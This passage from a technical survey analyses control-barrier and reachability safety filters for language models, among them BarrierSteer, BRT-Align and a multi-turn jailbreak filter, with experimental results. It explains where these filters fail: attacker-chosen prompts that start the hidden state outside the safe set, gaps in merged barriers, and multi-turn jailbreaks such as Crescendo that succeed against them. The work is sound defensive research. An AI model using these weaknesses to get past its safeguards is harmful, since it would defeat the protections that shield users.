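The second term is a bigger problem in high dimensions. The condition restricts u only along the gradient and leaves the other d − 1 directions free. If a planned step in 4,000 dimensions pointed in a random direction, on average only 1/4,000 of its squared length would lie along the gradient. The filter would leave nearly all of the step unchanged, and everything it leaves contributes to ‖u‖².

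Applying the bound repeatedly shows that the larger set b(h) ≥ −½·L·s·U²/α is invariant if no step has ‖u‖ above U and the condition also holds outside the original set. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a similar result for control systems that update at intervals, where a slightly expanded set is invariant if the sampling errors are small enough. In a physical system, an engineer can allow for the expansion by building a wall a little further back, but with a learned barrier, nobody knows what text the states just outside the boundary lead to.

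### Comparing the remedies

The table shows several remedies applied to the disc example. In the rows with shorter steps, the plan keeps the same velocity and the filter recalculates its correction at each step.

| Method | Final state | b |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, one step | (1.006, 0.500) | −0.261 |
| Two steps of length 0.5 | (0.908, 0.449) | −0.027 |
| Ten steps of length 0.1 | (0.878, 0.418) | 0.055 |
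| Margin for steps with ‖u‖ up to 0.6 | (0.806, 0.500) | 0.101 |
| Discrete-time condition at the endpoint, γ = 0.5 | (0.878, 0.366) | 0.095 |
| One linear correction of the planned endpoint | (0.955, 0.398) | −0.070 |
| Three linear corrections | (0.923, 0.385) | −0.0000003 |
| Exact projection of the planned endpoint | (0.923, 0.385) | 0 |

Smaller steps are the simplest remedy, but each one needs a new gradient, and they may not help where the gradient is close to zero. At h = (0.01, 0), near the centre of the disc, the condition allows u₁ to be as large as 50, although the whole disc is only 2 across. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, simulated a related failure with a linear model of a quadrotor and an elliptical safe set. The filter ran every millisecond, yet the state left the set after passing through points where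 the control had no immediate effect on b and the filter therefore allowed any control. Among other repairs, they suggest replacing the ellipse with several flat barriers, whose gradients never vanish, though the safe set must then be convex.

A margin makes the condition stricter by the largest error that curvature can cause. The method in the table, from *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021), uses a margin of half the step length times a bound on the second derivative of b along the motion. The margin must cover the longest permitted step, so the filter in the example moves the state backward along the first axis and leaves it further inside the set than necessary.

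A tighter bound gives a more useful margin. For a vehicle model with three state variables and steps of 0.1, an older formula based on worst-case constants gave a margin of about 10⁵⁰, while the curvature formula of Breeden and colleagues gave 0.13. With their method, the vehicle could also pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide, where the other methods they tested made it stop or turn away. For a neural barrier on thousands of activations, a designer would need a bound on L over the whole region that edits can reach. Tran and colleagues do not give one for BarrierSteer.

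The third remedy is to check b at the endpoint. *Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems Using Taylor's Theorem with Lagrange Remainder* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the endpoint's value of b as a Taylor expansion with an exact remainder, which is approximated numerically. The endpoint is certain to be safe if the approximate value of b exceeds the largest possible approximation error. The state may still leave the set and return between two checks. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) prevents this by adding a margin proportional to the step length.

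Robots need that protection because they physically pass through the intermediate states, but an activation editor doesn't need it because the network uses only the endpoint. The edit therefore has to find an endpoint that is inside the set and close to the planned one. With γ = 1, the discrete-time condition requires only that the endpoint be inside the set, and the closest such endpoint is the projection of the planned one onto the set. Liu and colleagues note that smaller values of γ also rule out some safe steps.

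Projection onto a disc has a simple formula, but projection with a neural barrier generally doesn't, so a practical substitute is to repeat a linear correction. In each round, the editor calculates b and its gradient at the current point, then moves along the gradient to where the linear approximation reaches zero. On the disc, the first correction leaves b at −0.07, the second at −0.001 and the third at about −0.0000003. The corrected point always stops slightly outside because the disc curves away from each tangent line, so the editor should aim for a small positive value instead of zero. With a neural barrier the corrections may not converge, but the editor can measure b at the final point and reject the edit if b is negative. This check takes one evaluation of the barrier and doesn't require a bound on curvature.

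### Where BarrierSteer starts its step

BarrierSteer's single correction per token may not bring the state into the set. One reason is curvature. Another is that the method evaluates the barrier and its gradient at the new state h_t but adds the corrected velocity to the previous state, h_(t−1). The proof follows the motion from h_t, so it describes a different step from the one the algorithm takes.

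With one flat barrier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, the effect of this mismatch is easy to calculate. If b(h_t) is negative, the edited state has

b(edited) = max( b(h_t), b(h_(t−1)) + α·|b(h_t)| ).

If the previous state was safe, the edited state is safe too, for any α and any size of change the network proposes. If the algorithm also stores each edited state as the next step's h_(t−1), a safe start guarantees that every later state at the edited layer is safe, so the half-space is invariant there. The published theorem covers only one step, and for a state already outside the set it guarantees only that the violation shrinks by a factor of e^(−α). The stronger result for a flat barrier may partly explain why such small values of α worked so well in the experiments.

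However, the edit can be larger than necessary. If b falls from 5 to −0.1 between two tokens and α = 0.1, BarrierSteer moves the state back to b = 5.01, while activation capping would move it only to b = 0.

Starting outside the safe set causes a more serious problem. Suppose b = −2 after the prompt and the network keeps computing states with b = −2. Each correction then raises the edited value by 2α, so the edited state takes 10 tokens to reach the set with α = 0.1 and 100 tokens with α = 0.01. An attacker who writes the prompt has some control over where the state starts, and a harmful answer can begin well before the hundredth token.

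With a curved barrier, a safe previous state may not be enough to keep the next state safe. For a single coordinate x with b(x) = x² − 1, the unsafe region lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the planned velocity is 1.6, which moves the state from −1.1, which is safe, to 0.5, which is not. The filter evaluates the barrier and its gradient at 0.5, where the gradient is 1 and the condition with α = 0.1 requires only a velocity of at least 0.075. It therefore accepts the plan and leaves the state at 0.5. If it had used the barrier and gradient at −1.1, it would have limited the velocity to about 0.01 and kept the state safe.

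This failure occurs only when the state jumps past the point where the gradient changes direction. How often that happens depends on the size of the jumps between tokens and the shape of the learned boundary, and Tran and colleagues report neither. A disc is less prone to this failure. If the state moves from (0.9, 0) to (1.2, 0.5), BarrierSteer's rule with α = 0.1 gives (0.742, 0.309), which is well inside the set.

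BarrierSteer also waits until a state is unsafe before it acts. This would be too late for a robot, so *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) makes the filter act earlier by enlarging the unsafe region by the distance the robot can travel in one control step. An activation editor can wait because it can replace an unsafe vector before any later layer uses it. But the replacement then has to be safe, so the final check on b is more important.

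### A discrete barrier in a robot's latent space

In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (November 2026) tested an endpoint condition with a learned barrier. They planned the movements of a seven-jointed robot arm around a cylindrical obstacle. An autoencoder compressed the arm's joint angles and hand position into seven numbers, z, and the planner changed z in small steps until the decoded hand position reached the target.

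At each step, the planner proposes a new point without considering the obstacle. It accepts the point if b(next) ≥ (1 − α)·b(now). Otherwise, it makes one linear correction along the gradient of b. Unlike BarrierSteer, it computes this gradient at the same point it corrects. But it does not check b again after the correction, and it caps the correction at one times the gradient. For example, if b falls short of the threshold by 1 and the gradient has length 0.5, the full correction would be four times the gradient, so the capped one makes up only a quarter of the shortfall.

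Ravula and Ramesh tested each value of α on 500 planning problems and checked the decoded movements with an exact geometric simulator. The table shows the results for a fixed obstacle, in per cent.

| α | Steps corrected | No collision | Target reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 88.2 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| 0.20 | 37.9 | 82.0 | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| 1 | 19.7 | 58.4 | 99.0 | 58.0 |

In theory, α affects only how the state approaches the boundary, and a plan that starts safe should not collide at any of these values. In the experiment, however, the share of plans with a collision rose from 11.8% to 41.6%. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the rise to larger steps, for which the linear correction is less accurate. Even at α = 0, where b should never fall, more than a tenth of the plans collided. Errors in the learned barrier could cause this, as could the decoder, which can turn a safe change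 in z into an unsafe movement.

The barrier still achieved a best success rate of 75.6%, 12 points higher than a conventional collision classifier with the best of 35 settings. Success reached 83.8% when the obstacle could be in any of four positions, but only 33.0% when its position and size were random. In the random case, b averaged −0.28 before correction, so the planner was often already outside the learned set, where the condition requires only slow progress back toward it. Ravula and Ramesh also blame the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles and so did not visit the same states as the corrected one.

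The state had seven dimensions, and the researchers could determine exactly whether the arm hit something. Researchers who steer language models work with thousands of dimensions and have to use another model to classify the text as harmful or harmless.

### What merging does to the safe set

Suppose a state has to satisfy K barriers at once. The exact safe set consists of the states where the smallest b_k is non-negative, but the minimum has a kink wherever two barriers tie, so its gradient jumps. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, replace it with a smooth function, which BarrierSteer adopts:

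B(h) = −(1/κ)·ln( e^(−κ·b₁(h)) + … + e^(−κ·b_K(h)) ).

They prove that B lies between the smallest b_k minus ln(K)/κ and the smallest b_k itself. Any state with B ≥ 0 therefore satisfies every constraint, but B is also negative at some states that satisfy them all. A larger κ brings B closer to the smallest b_k.

If all K barriers have the same value b, then B = b − ln(K)/κ. More generally, because the exponential function is convex, B is at most the average barrier value minus ln(K)/κ. The merged set therefore contains only states where the average barrier value is at least ln(K)/κ.

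Tran and colleagues do not calculate this gap, but it follows from their settings. In the HarmBench experiments, K = 4 and κ = 100, so the gap is 0.014, which is probably negligible. They used κ = 0.01 to combine the 14 barriers trained on WildGuardMix, which makes the gap ln(14)/0.01, or about 264. The next table lists the calculated gap and the harmful rates they measured at different values of κ.

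| κ | Lowest average barrier value in the merged set (calculated) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 264 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 88 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.26 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 9.02 |
| 50 | 0.053 | 7.59 |

Once every barrier is non-negative at a safe state, higher values there no longer reduce the training loss. The loss therefore does not push the barriers into the hundreds, though nothing prevents them from getting there, and Tran and colleagues do not report their range. Unless the values are that large, the merged set at κ = 0.01 is empty, and the invariance theorem is true but applies to no state. The lowest harmful rates occurred where the merged set was most likely to be empty. The rate was about nine times higher at κ = 50, where the merged set is close to the intended one.

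This may happen because a small κ makes the correction much stronger. Suppose 13 barriers have the value 1 and one has the value −1. At κ = 50, B is almost exactly −1, and with α = 1, as in these tests, the filter has to make B rise at a rate of 1. At κ = 0.01, B is about −263, so the required rate is 263. The direction of the correction also changes, because the gradient of B is a weighted average of the separate barriers' gradients. The violated barrier's weight falls from nearly 100% to about 7%, so the filter pushes in a direction that averages all 14 categories. BarrierSteer still acts only when at least one separate barrier is negative, so it doesn't edit every token just because the merged set is empty.

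Tran and colleagues attribute the result to the broader direction, because a small κ takes more categories into account. Their results with other merging rules support this. Correcting only the two most violated constraints gave a harmful rate of 10.60%, compared with 1.82% for the quadratic program that enforced all 14. But κ changes both the strength and the direction, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributes. Adding ln(K)/κ back to B would remove most of the extra strength without changing the direction. Molnar and Ames allow for a shift of this kind, although the merged set could then include states that violate some constraints.

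A test on Gemma-2-9B suggests that the extra strength can reduce the model's general ability. With four barriers and α = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 increases the gap from 0.014 to 1.4. The MMLU score fell from 71.04% to 44.28%. Static attacks failed at every value of κ, and the adaptive attack's success rate changed little, at 54% for both κ = 100 and κ = 1. The harmful rates for the 14 merged barriers were reported without any such measure of ability.

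Even a moderate gap between B and the true minimum can exclude safe states that a system needs to pass through. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) shows that B is close to the true minimum except where several barriers are nearly tied for the smallest value. In its example, a robot has to pass between two obstacles. The smaller of its two barriers reaches at most 0.396 in the passage, but where the two are equal, the merged barrier requires both to be at least 0.462, so the merged set blocks a safe passage.

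Their remedy is to keep the exact minimum and separately enforce every barrier whose value is within a small tolerance of it. If integration is exact and some control satisfies all these constraints at once, the original set is invariant without any shrinkage. High dimension makes such a control more likely to exist. Molnar and Ames prove that constraints can conflict only if some combination of their gradients with non-negative weights cancels out. Fourteen gradients in the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2-1.5B will rarely cancel exactly, though nearly opposite ones can still require very large edits.

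Computing time is a greater obstacle. Tran and colleagues measured 35 milliseconds per steered token when enforcing 12 barriers separately, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for the merged version. With 60 barriers, the times were 275 and 8.8 milliseconds. Enforcing only the nearly tied barriers would take less time than enforcing them all separately whenever few are close to the minimum.

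## Sets that cannot be held, and predicting an exit in advance

An editor that can overwrite the whole hidden state can keep it in any set. If the size of the edit is capped, some acceptable states may lead out of the set whatever the editor does. From those states, a filter that intervenes only at the boundary acts too late. Control theory provides a method for identifying such states in advance, and researchers have adapted it to language models, both for single responses and for whole conversations.

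### Acceptable states that lead to a crash

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) also uses the example of a driver heading for a wall, who may be going too fast to stop even though the car's position is still acceptable.

Let D be the distance to the wall, v the speed toward it and a the strongest possible braking. The car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it can stay out of the wall exactly when D ≥ v²/(2a). If a is 8 m/s², a car ten metres away can be going at most 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses this as a barrier for a moving car:

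b = D − v²/(2a).

If the driver brakes at rate u, then db/dt = −v·(1 − u/a). Under full braking, u = a and this derivative is zero, so b stays constant and a car that starts with b ≥ 0 stops in time.

The driver can avoid a crash forever exactly when D ≥ v²/(2a). The states that meet this condition form the largest controlled-invariant subset of the acceptable states, also called the viability kernel. Weaker brakes make the kernel smaller, even though the wall stays in the same place.

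The backward reachable tube contains the states from which every allowed control leads to failure within time T. With no time limit, it contains every state outside the largest controlled-invariant subset.

### A recursion that looks ahead

A value function finds both sets at once. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the version for systems that move in steps:

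V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.

Here h(s) is a margin function, unrelated to the hidden state h, that is negative exactly when s is a failure state. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts from s and takes the best possible actions.

Suppose a car is heading toward a wall. At each step the driver can lower the speed by 1 or leave it unchanged, and the car then moves forward by its speed. The margin is the distance to the wall. At distance 5 and speed 4, braking at every step moves the car 3, then 2, then 1, which takes it 1 past the wall. So V is −1, although the margin is 5. At distance 6 and the same speed, V is 0 because the car can stop exactly at the wall.

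If V(s) ≥ 0, then h(s) ≥ 0 and some action leads to a state where V is at least as large. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form a controlled-invariant set, and V satisfies the discrete barrier condition for every γ. This proof of invariance still works if V(s) is smaller than the right-hand side of the recursion, so a learned V that is too low in this sense gives a conservative but valid guarantee. The proof fails if V(s) exceeds the right-hand side at even one reachable state.

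Computing V exactly on a grid is hopeless in high dimensions, since ten grid points per coordinate would mean 10^d points. Researchers train neural networks instead, usually on a discounted version:

V(s) = (1−γ)·h(s) + γ·min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Discounting gives the recursion a unique solution that learning can converge to, as Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) explain in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. But it also raises V, because the present margin is never smaller than the minimum, so a doomed state can receive a positive value. Nakamura and colleagues, who apply the method to robots with learned dynamics, acknowledge that even an optimal solution gives an assurance only relative to the training data. Tabbara and colleagues require V to exceed a small positive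 threshold to allow for learning errors.

### A limited edit is like a weak brake

The limit on edit size matters in the same way as the strength of the brakes. For example, suppose a network multiplies one component x of its hidden state by 1.5 at each step, an editor then adds u, and the acceptable range for x is −10 to 10. If |u| can be at most 1, the editor can keep x in that range indefinitely only if x starts between −2 and 2, because at x = 2 the growth per step is exactly 1, the most the editor can cancel. From x = 3, the best edits give 3.5, 4.25, 5.38, 7.06, 9.59 and then 13.39, so x stays in the acceptable range for five more steps after its exit has become unavoidable.

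High dimension makes this worse when many directions grow at once. If 400 perpendicular directions all grow by this factor and the whole edit can have length at most 1, the state must stay within a ball of radius 2. If the state has equal components in all 400 directions, each can be at most 0.1.

An editor may also have a budget for the whole response. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) treats steering as the allocation of a fixed budget across tokens and proves stability for a linear model of how the text responds. An invariance proof would have to include the remaining budget in the state, as one of the spacecraft examples of Hobbs and colleagues does with fuel. The same hidden vector could then be safe early in a response but impossible to keep in the safe set later, when less budget remains.

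Limited control also matters when the intervention is a written message. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports an experiment on controlling the formality of a model's text. Five turns of feedback to Gemma3-4B, a small open model, made barely half of the possible range reachable.

### BRT-Align: forecasting offensive text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces BRT-Align, named after the backward reachable tube. The state is the hidden vector of the latest token at layer 20, and each new token is one time step. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets.

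Their definition of the tube includes the editor's control, but the value they train does not:

V(state at token t) = the smallest margin from token t to the end of the response.

A negative value therefore means that the unedited model will write something offensive, but an edit might still prevent it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) keeps the maximum over actions in its guardrail for language-model agents, but the guardrail replaces the agent's text, such as a driving command, rather than editing hidden states.

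The uncontrolled value could still support a theorem. If V were exact, the unedited model would move from any state with V > 0 to another such state, so this set would be forward-invariant without any control. The editor would only have to move a state into the set once. The theorem would need four conditions:

- The layer-20 vector determines the rest of the response. In fact, the response also depends on stored information about earlier tokens, which Karnik and Bansal leave out to keep the dimension fixed.
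- The model always picks the most probable token, as they assume. With random sampling, a prompt whose most probable answer is a refusal can still have a substantial chance of a harmful one, as Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, show.
- The learned V is positive only where the true V is.
- From every flagged state, some permitted edit reaches the set, and the editor finds it.

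Karnik and Bansal do not prove that these conditions hold. The third is especially doubtful after an edit. V is trained only on data from ordinary responses, but *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost surely produces hidden states that no prompt can produce. The editor also chooses the candidate with the highest learned value, which favours points where V is too high.

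The training prompts came from BeaverTails, which has about 301,000 prompts, and each model wrote its own responses. Karnik and Bansal trained two versions of V, both small neural networks. The terminal version predicts the margin at the end of the response. The recursive version uses the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99, without the maximum over actions.

Discounting limits how far ahead the recursive version can warn of an exit. If the margin stays at its maximum of 0.5 until the text reaches an offensiveness probability of 0.6, even a perfectly learned V would be positive, and so give no warning, 19 or more tokens before that point. If the text instead reaches a point where the classifier considers it certainly offensive, V would give no warning 69 or more tokens before.

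As a monitor on Llama2-7B, the recursive version correctly classified 98.5% of offensive responses and 75.0% of inoffensive ones, compared with 96.0% and 84.0% for the terminal version. SaP, the polytope method of Chen and colleagues, flagged nearly every response, while RE-Control, an earlier method that also learns a value function, flagged almost none. The recursive version raised its first correct alarm after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, and the terminal version after 10 to 29. Only 14% of Llama's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. At that rate, about 60% of the recursive version's alarms would be false.

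### How large BRT-Align's edits are

When V falls to or below a threshold, BRT-Align samples edits from a ball of radius R and applies the one that gives the highest V. For prompts that drew offensive responses without steering, the table shows the percentage of responses that became inoffensive, averaged over BeaverTails and two other sets of prompts. R is the radius for the recursive version, and the norm is the length of the longest layer-20 vector.

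| Model | Largest norm | R | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, terminal | BRT-Align, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 80 | 100 | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 3,024 | 120 | 19.0 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 218 | 80 | 21.6 | 38.0 | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 117.5 | 120 | 29.9 | 16.9 | 28.6 | 54.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14,144 | 4,000 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 61.0 | 67.4 |

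On Qwen and Falcon, the largest permitted edit, R, is longer than any hidden state that Karnik and Bansal measured. The editor could cancel any of those states completely, so the limit hardly restricts it. On Llama, R is only 4% of the largest hidden-state norm, so an unavoidable exit is more plausible. But a few unusual tokens may account for the largest norms, in which case the limit would be looser for typical states.

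Random sampling in high dimensions makes the edits large, although Karnik and Bansal describe them as minimal. In the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen's hidden state, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so if the samples are uniform and R is 100, fewer than one in a million is shorter than 99. With 100 samples, the best would typically move only about 6 units along the gradient of V. An edit of length 6 along the gradient could therefore raise V by about as much, if V is roughly linear over that distance.

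The large edits had some effect on the text. On Qwen, the similarity score between prompt and response fell from 0.564 with SaP to 0.466 with the recursive version. One steered Llama response included an invitation to imagine being a "5000mm snowstorm". But BRT-Align needs no gradients while the model runs, and it was about twice as fast as SaP on Qwen (0.79 seconds per response compared with 1.56).

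The improvement over all prompts was smaller than expected from the table. Without steering, 98.1% of gpt-oss-20b's responses were inoffensive. If the recursive version fixed 67.4% of the rest, the rate should have risen to about 99.4%, but it reached only 98.3%. Steering probably made some other responses offensive. SaP fixed 40.3% of the offensive responses, but the overall rate fell slightly to 98.0%. Many responses may therefore be so close to the threshold that almost any disturbance changes their label.

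The same classifier defined the margin and scored the final responses, so these results measure how well BRT-Align's responses score on that classifier. Karnik and Bansal chose R and the alarm threshold using the BeaverTails test set and leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### A barrier for whole conversations

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several turns. They might ask about heist films, then about how the characters plan, and finally for a plan of their own. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) built a filter to predict whether the next query will draw a harmful answer.

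A separate embedding model converts every query and response into a vector, and a small neural network learns to update a state of 768 numbers after each turn. A second network learns to predict the embedding of the response from this state and the query. The filter uses this state instead of the chat model's hidden activations, so it also works on models whose activations are inaccessible.

A third network predicts a safety rating for the coming response, from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe. The filter's score is

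score = P(rating 5) − the largest probability of any other rating.

The filter blocks the query if the score is at least −η, where η is a threshold the designer chooses. The barrier at a state is η plus the highest score over all queries the user might send next. Unlike the barriers elsewhere, this barrier is negative on the safe set.

Four attack methods generated the training data, which consist of 5,327 attack conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, 2,254 of them successful. GPT-4o rated every turn. The networks are trained to predict the embeddings and ratings, and are penalized if the next turn's score is too high. This penalty omits the last three turns of each conversation, where Hu and colleagues assume that the state may already be outside the invariant set. Adding the penalty lowered the success rate of one attack, ActorAttack, on GPT-3.5-turbo from 38.5% to 13.5%.

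### The claim of invariant safety

Hu and colleagues claim invariant safety at each turn of a conversation. Their theorem requires that every query the user might send at any turn score below −η, and that every possible next query do so too. This would prove that real conversations stay safe only if several further conditions held.

The predicted ratings would have to be correct, since the proof assumes that a response predicted to be safe is safe. The learned update would have to match the real conversation. The conditions would also have to hold at every state that some sequence of queries can reach. The theorem requires them only along one conversation and only two turns ahead, whereas the value recursion covers all later steps.

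Finally, someone would have to specify the set of possible queries and find the worst one. Hu and colleagues avoid this in a corollary by assuming that each attack query is already the worst possible. They don't prove this assumption or bound the networks' errors, and they list the reliance on known attack strategies as a limitation.

The filter can always block the query, so no state of the conversation makes failure unavoidable, whereas a driver with weak brakes may already be going too fast to stop in time. The remaining failures must come from queries that the predictor wrongly scored as safe.

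The next table shows results in per cent for η = 0.001. The first three columns are attack success rates on 200 harmful behaviours, without and with the filter, and the last is MMLU accuracy.

| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.5 → 4.0 | 56.0 → 23.5 | 78.5 → 37.5 | 67.8 → 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 | 87.0 → 62.7 |
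| o1 | 51.0 → 9.0 | 44.5 → 28.0 | 53.0 → 21.0 | 78.5 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 → 4.0 | 45.0 → 18.0 | 40.5 → 15.0 | 66.0 → 46.7 |
| Phi-4 | 40.5 → 1.5 | 38.0 → 15.5 | 33.0 → 12.0 | 78.5 → 56.1 |

The filter transferred well from GPT-3.5-turbo to other models. It reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 35.5% to 4.0% on GPT-5 and from 54.0% to 11.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Crescendo was harder to stop on Claude, where its success rate fell only from 37.0% to 30.0%.

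The filter sharply reduced general-knowledge performance, blocking 28% to 30% of the MMLU questions that each model would otherwise have answered correctly. The share is similar across models because the filter does not use their internals. Conversational ability declined less, and GPT-4o's MTBench score fell from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.4% to 2.6% for GPT-4o and from 5.2% to 12.2% for GPT-5.

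With η = 0, GPT-4o kept an MMLU score of 85.1%, but Crescendo succeeded 48.5% of the time and Opposite-day 64.5%. This is a large change for a difference of 0.001 in a score that ranges from −1 to 1, so many queries must lie very close to the boundary. In the heist conversation, the request for a plan scored 0.0002, while a question about a scene in a film scored −0.0009. A proof based on this boundary would need error bounds for the networks that are smaller than such gaps. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise.

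They also tested what they call an adaptive attack, which generates three versions of each Crescendo query and sends the one with the highest score. With η = 0, it succeeded 43.5% of the time against the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 43.0% for the original attack. But the filter is most likely to block the highest-scoring query, so an attacker trying to evade the filter would look for a harmful query with a low score.

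## Proving invariance for the network's own dynamics

Editing a hidden state can put it inside a set at one layer, but later layers may move it out again. A stronger proof would show that the network's own equations keep the state in the set. For the normalisation layers found in nearly all transformers, this takes one line of algebra. Researchers have also certified invariance for small networks defined by a differential equation. Their theorems about transformers apply to an idealised, continuous version.

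### Bounds from normalisation

Normalisation layers rescale a hidden state so that its size stays manageable. A common version divides h by the root mean square of its entries:

N(h) = h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d).

The squares of the new entries add up to d, so the output has length √d. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) has a mean square of 7.5 and becomes roughly (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46), which has length 2. With d = 4,096, the length is 64 for every prompt. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the output slightly shorter but never longer. The layer then multiplies each entry by a trained factor, which stretches the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid.

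This bound needs no filter and no assumption about the prompt, and it is exact in any dimension. But it does not distinguish states by their meaning. If the sphere contains a state that leads to a refusal, it also contains the states that lead to harmful answers, and it contains −h whenever it contains h. The bound helps safety proofs only indirectly, by confining the state to a bounded region.

The location of the normalisation layers also matters. In the transformer block that Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe, normalisation follows each addition, so the stream stays on the ellipsoid. Many later models, including the Llama family, normalise only the copy of the stream that each block reads, so the stream itself can grow. Consistent with this, Karnik and Bansal found layer-20 vectors in Llama2-7B with lengths of up to 3,024, far above that model's √d of 64.

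### FI-ODE: a certificate for every point on the boundary

A neural ODE replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation. A small network computes the velocity of the state, a numerical solver follows the motion for a fixed time, and the final state gives the output. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues note that the solver makes such models harder to scale than the alternatives. But neural ODEs suit invariance proofs because the equation in the theorem defines the network, so the first premise holds apart from the solver's numerical errors.

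Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, train neural ODEs and then certify them. They describe the safe set with a Lyapunov function V, a non-negative function that should decrease as the state moves. The set contains all states with V ≤ c, so in barrier notation b = c − V. The velocity also depends on an input x, such as an image or the physical constants of a machine, and the true input may differ from x by up to ε. The set is invariant for all such inputs if

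dV/dt ≤ −ε·L_V·L_f at every boundary point.

L_f limits how fast the velocity changes with the input, and L_V limits how fast V changes with the state. Changing the input by ε therefore changes the velocity by at most L_f·ε and dV/dt by at most L_V·L_f·ε. The required rate of decrease is at least this large, so V still does not rise at the boundary, and Nagumo's theorem implies that the set is invariant.

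Training only encourages the inequality at sampled states. To prove it on the whole boundary, Huang and colleagues lay a grid of points so that every boundary point has a grid point nearby. They then bound how much dV/dt can vary in the small cell around each grid point, using either Lipschitz constants or CROWN, a program that bounds a network's output over a box of inputs by enclosing each non-linear function between straight lines. If the inequality holds throughout every cell, it holds at every boundary point.

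The main example is a simulated segway controlled by a three-layer network. The segway's three state variables are its tilt, its speed and the rate at which the tilt changes. The certificate has to hold when each physical constant in the equations is off by up to 2%. The table shows how often the segway stayed in the set when started from 1,000 states chosen to make it fail.

| Training | Exact constants (%) | Worst constants within 2% (%) | What the proof covers |
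|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Lyapunov training | 90.2 | 52.6 | Nothing |
| With samples concentrated on the boundary | 100 | 68.9 | Exact constants |
| With adversarial training | 100 | 97.8 | Exact constants |
| With both | 100 | 100 | All constants within 2% |

The controller trained with boundary samples but no adversarial training had a valid proof of invariance, yet it left the set in 31.1% of the trials with altered constants. The proof applied only to the original constants. Extending it to all constants within 2% of the original values raised the computing time from 3.1 seconds to 55 minutes, even with only three state variables.

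### From three state variables to ten

Huang and colleagues also certified image classifiers. The state is a list of ten probabilities, one for each class, and the image is the input x. A safety filter inside the equation keeps the probabilities non-negative and their sum equal to 1. At each moment, it replaces the velocity that the network outputs with the closest one whose entries sum to zero and that lowers no probability faster than about twice its current value. Suppose a three-class network outputs the velocity (−0.5, 0.1, 0.1) when the state is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The first probability may fall at a rate of at most 0.2, so the filter returns (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The set of allowed states has flat sides, so a solver that takes short enough steps does not leave it either.

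The function V is 1 minus the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, so the two are tied on the boundary, where V = 1. Every run starts at a tie, with all ten probabilities at 0.1, so the certificate has to show that the correct class takes the lead and that no other class overtakes it. In this network L_V = √2 and L_f = 1, so for image changes of length up to 0.141, the lead has to grow at a rate of at least 0.2 at every possible tie.

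The next table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). An image counts as certified if the proof covers every change up to the stated length.

| Images | Length of change | Correct, unchanged (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

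On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the images withstood the attacks but had no proof of robustness. Some of these may be vulnerable to better attacks, and for others the bounds may be too loose. Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the limits on the Lipschitz constants. It classified 82.83% of unchanged images and 74.81% of attacked images correctly, both better than the certified network, but they could not certify any images. A network can therefore be more robust in tests and still be impossible to certify with a given method. Language models are trained for performance, without such limits.

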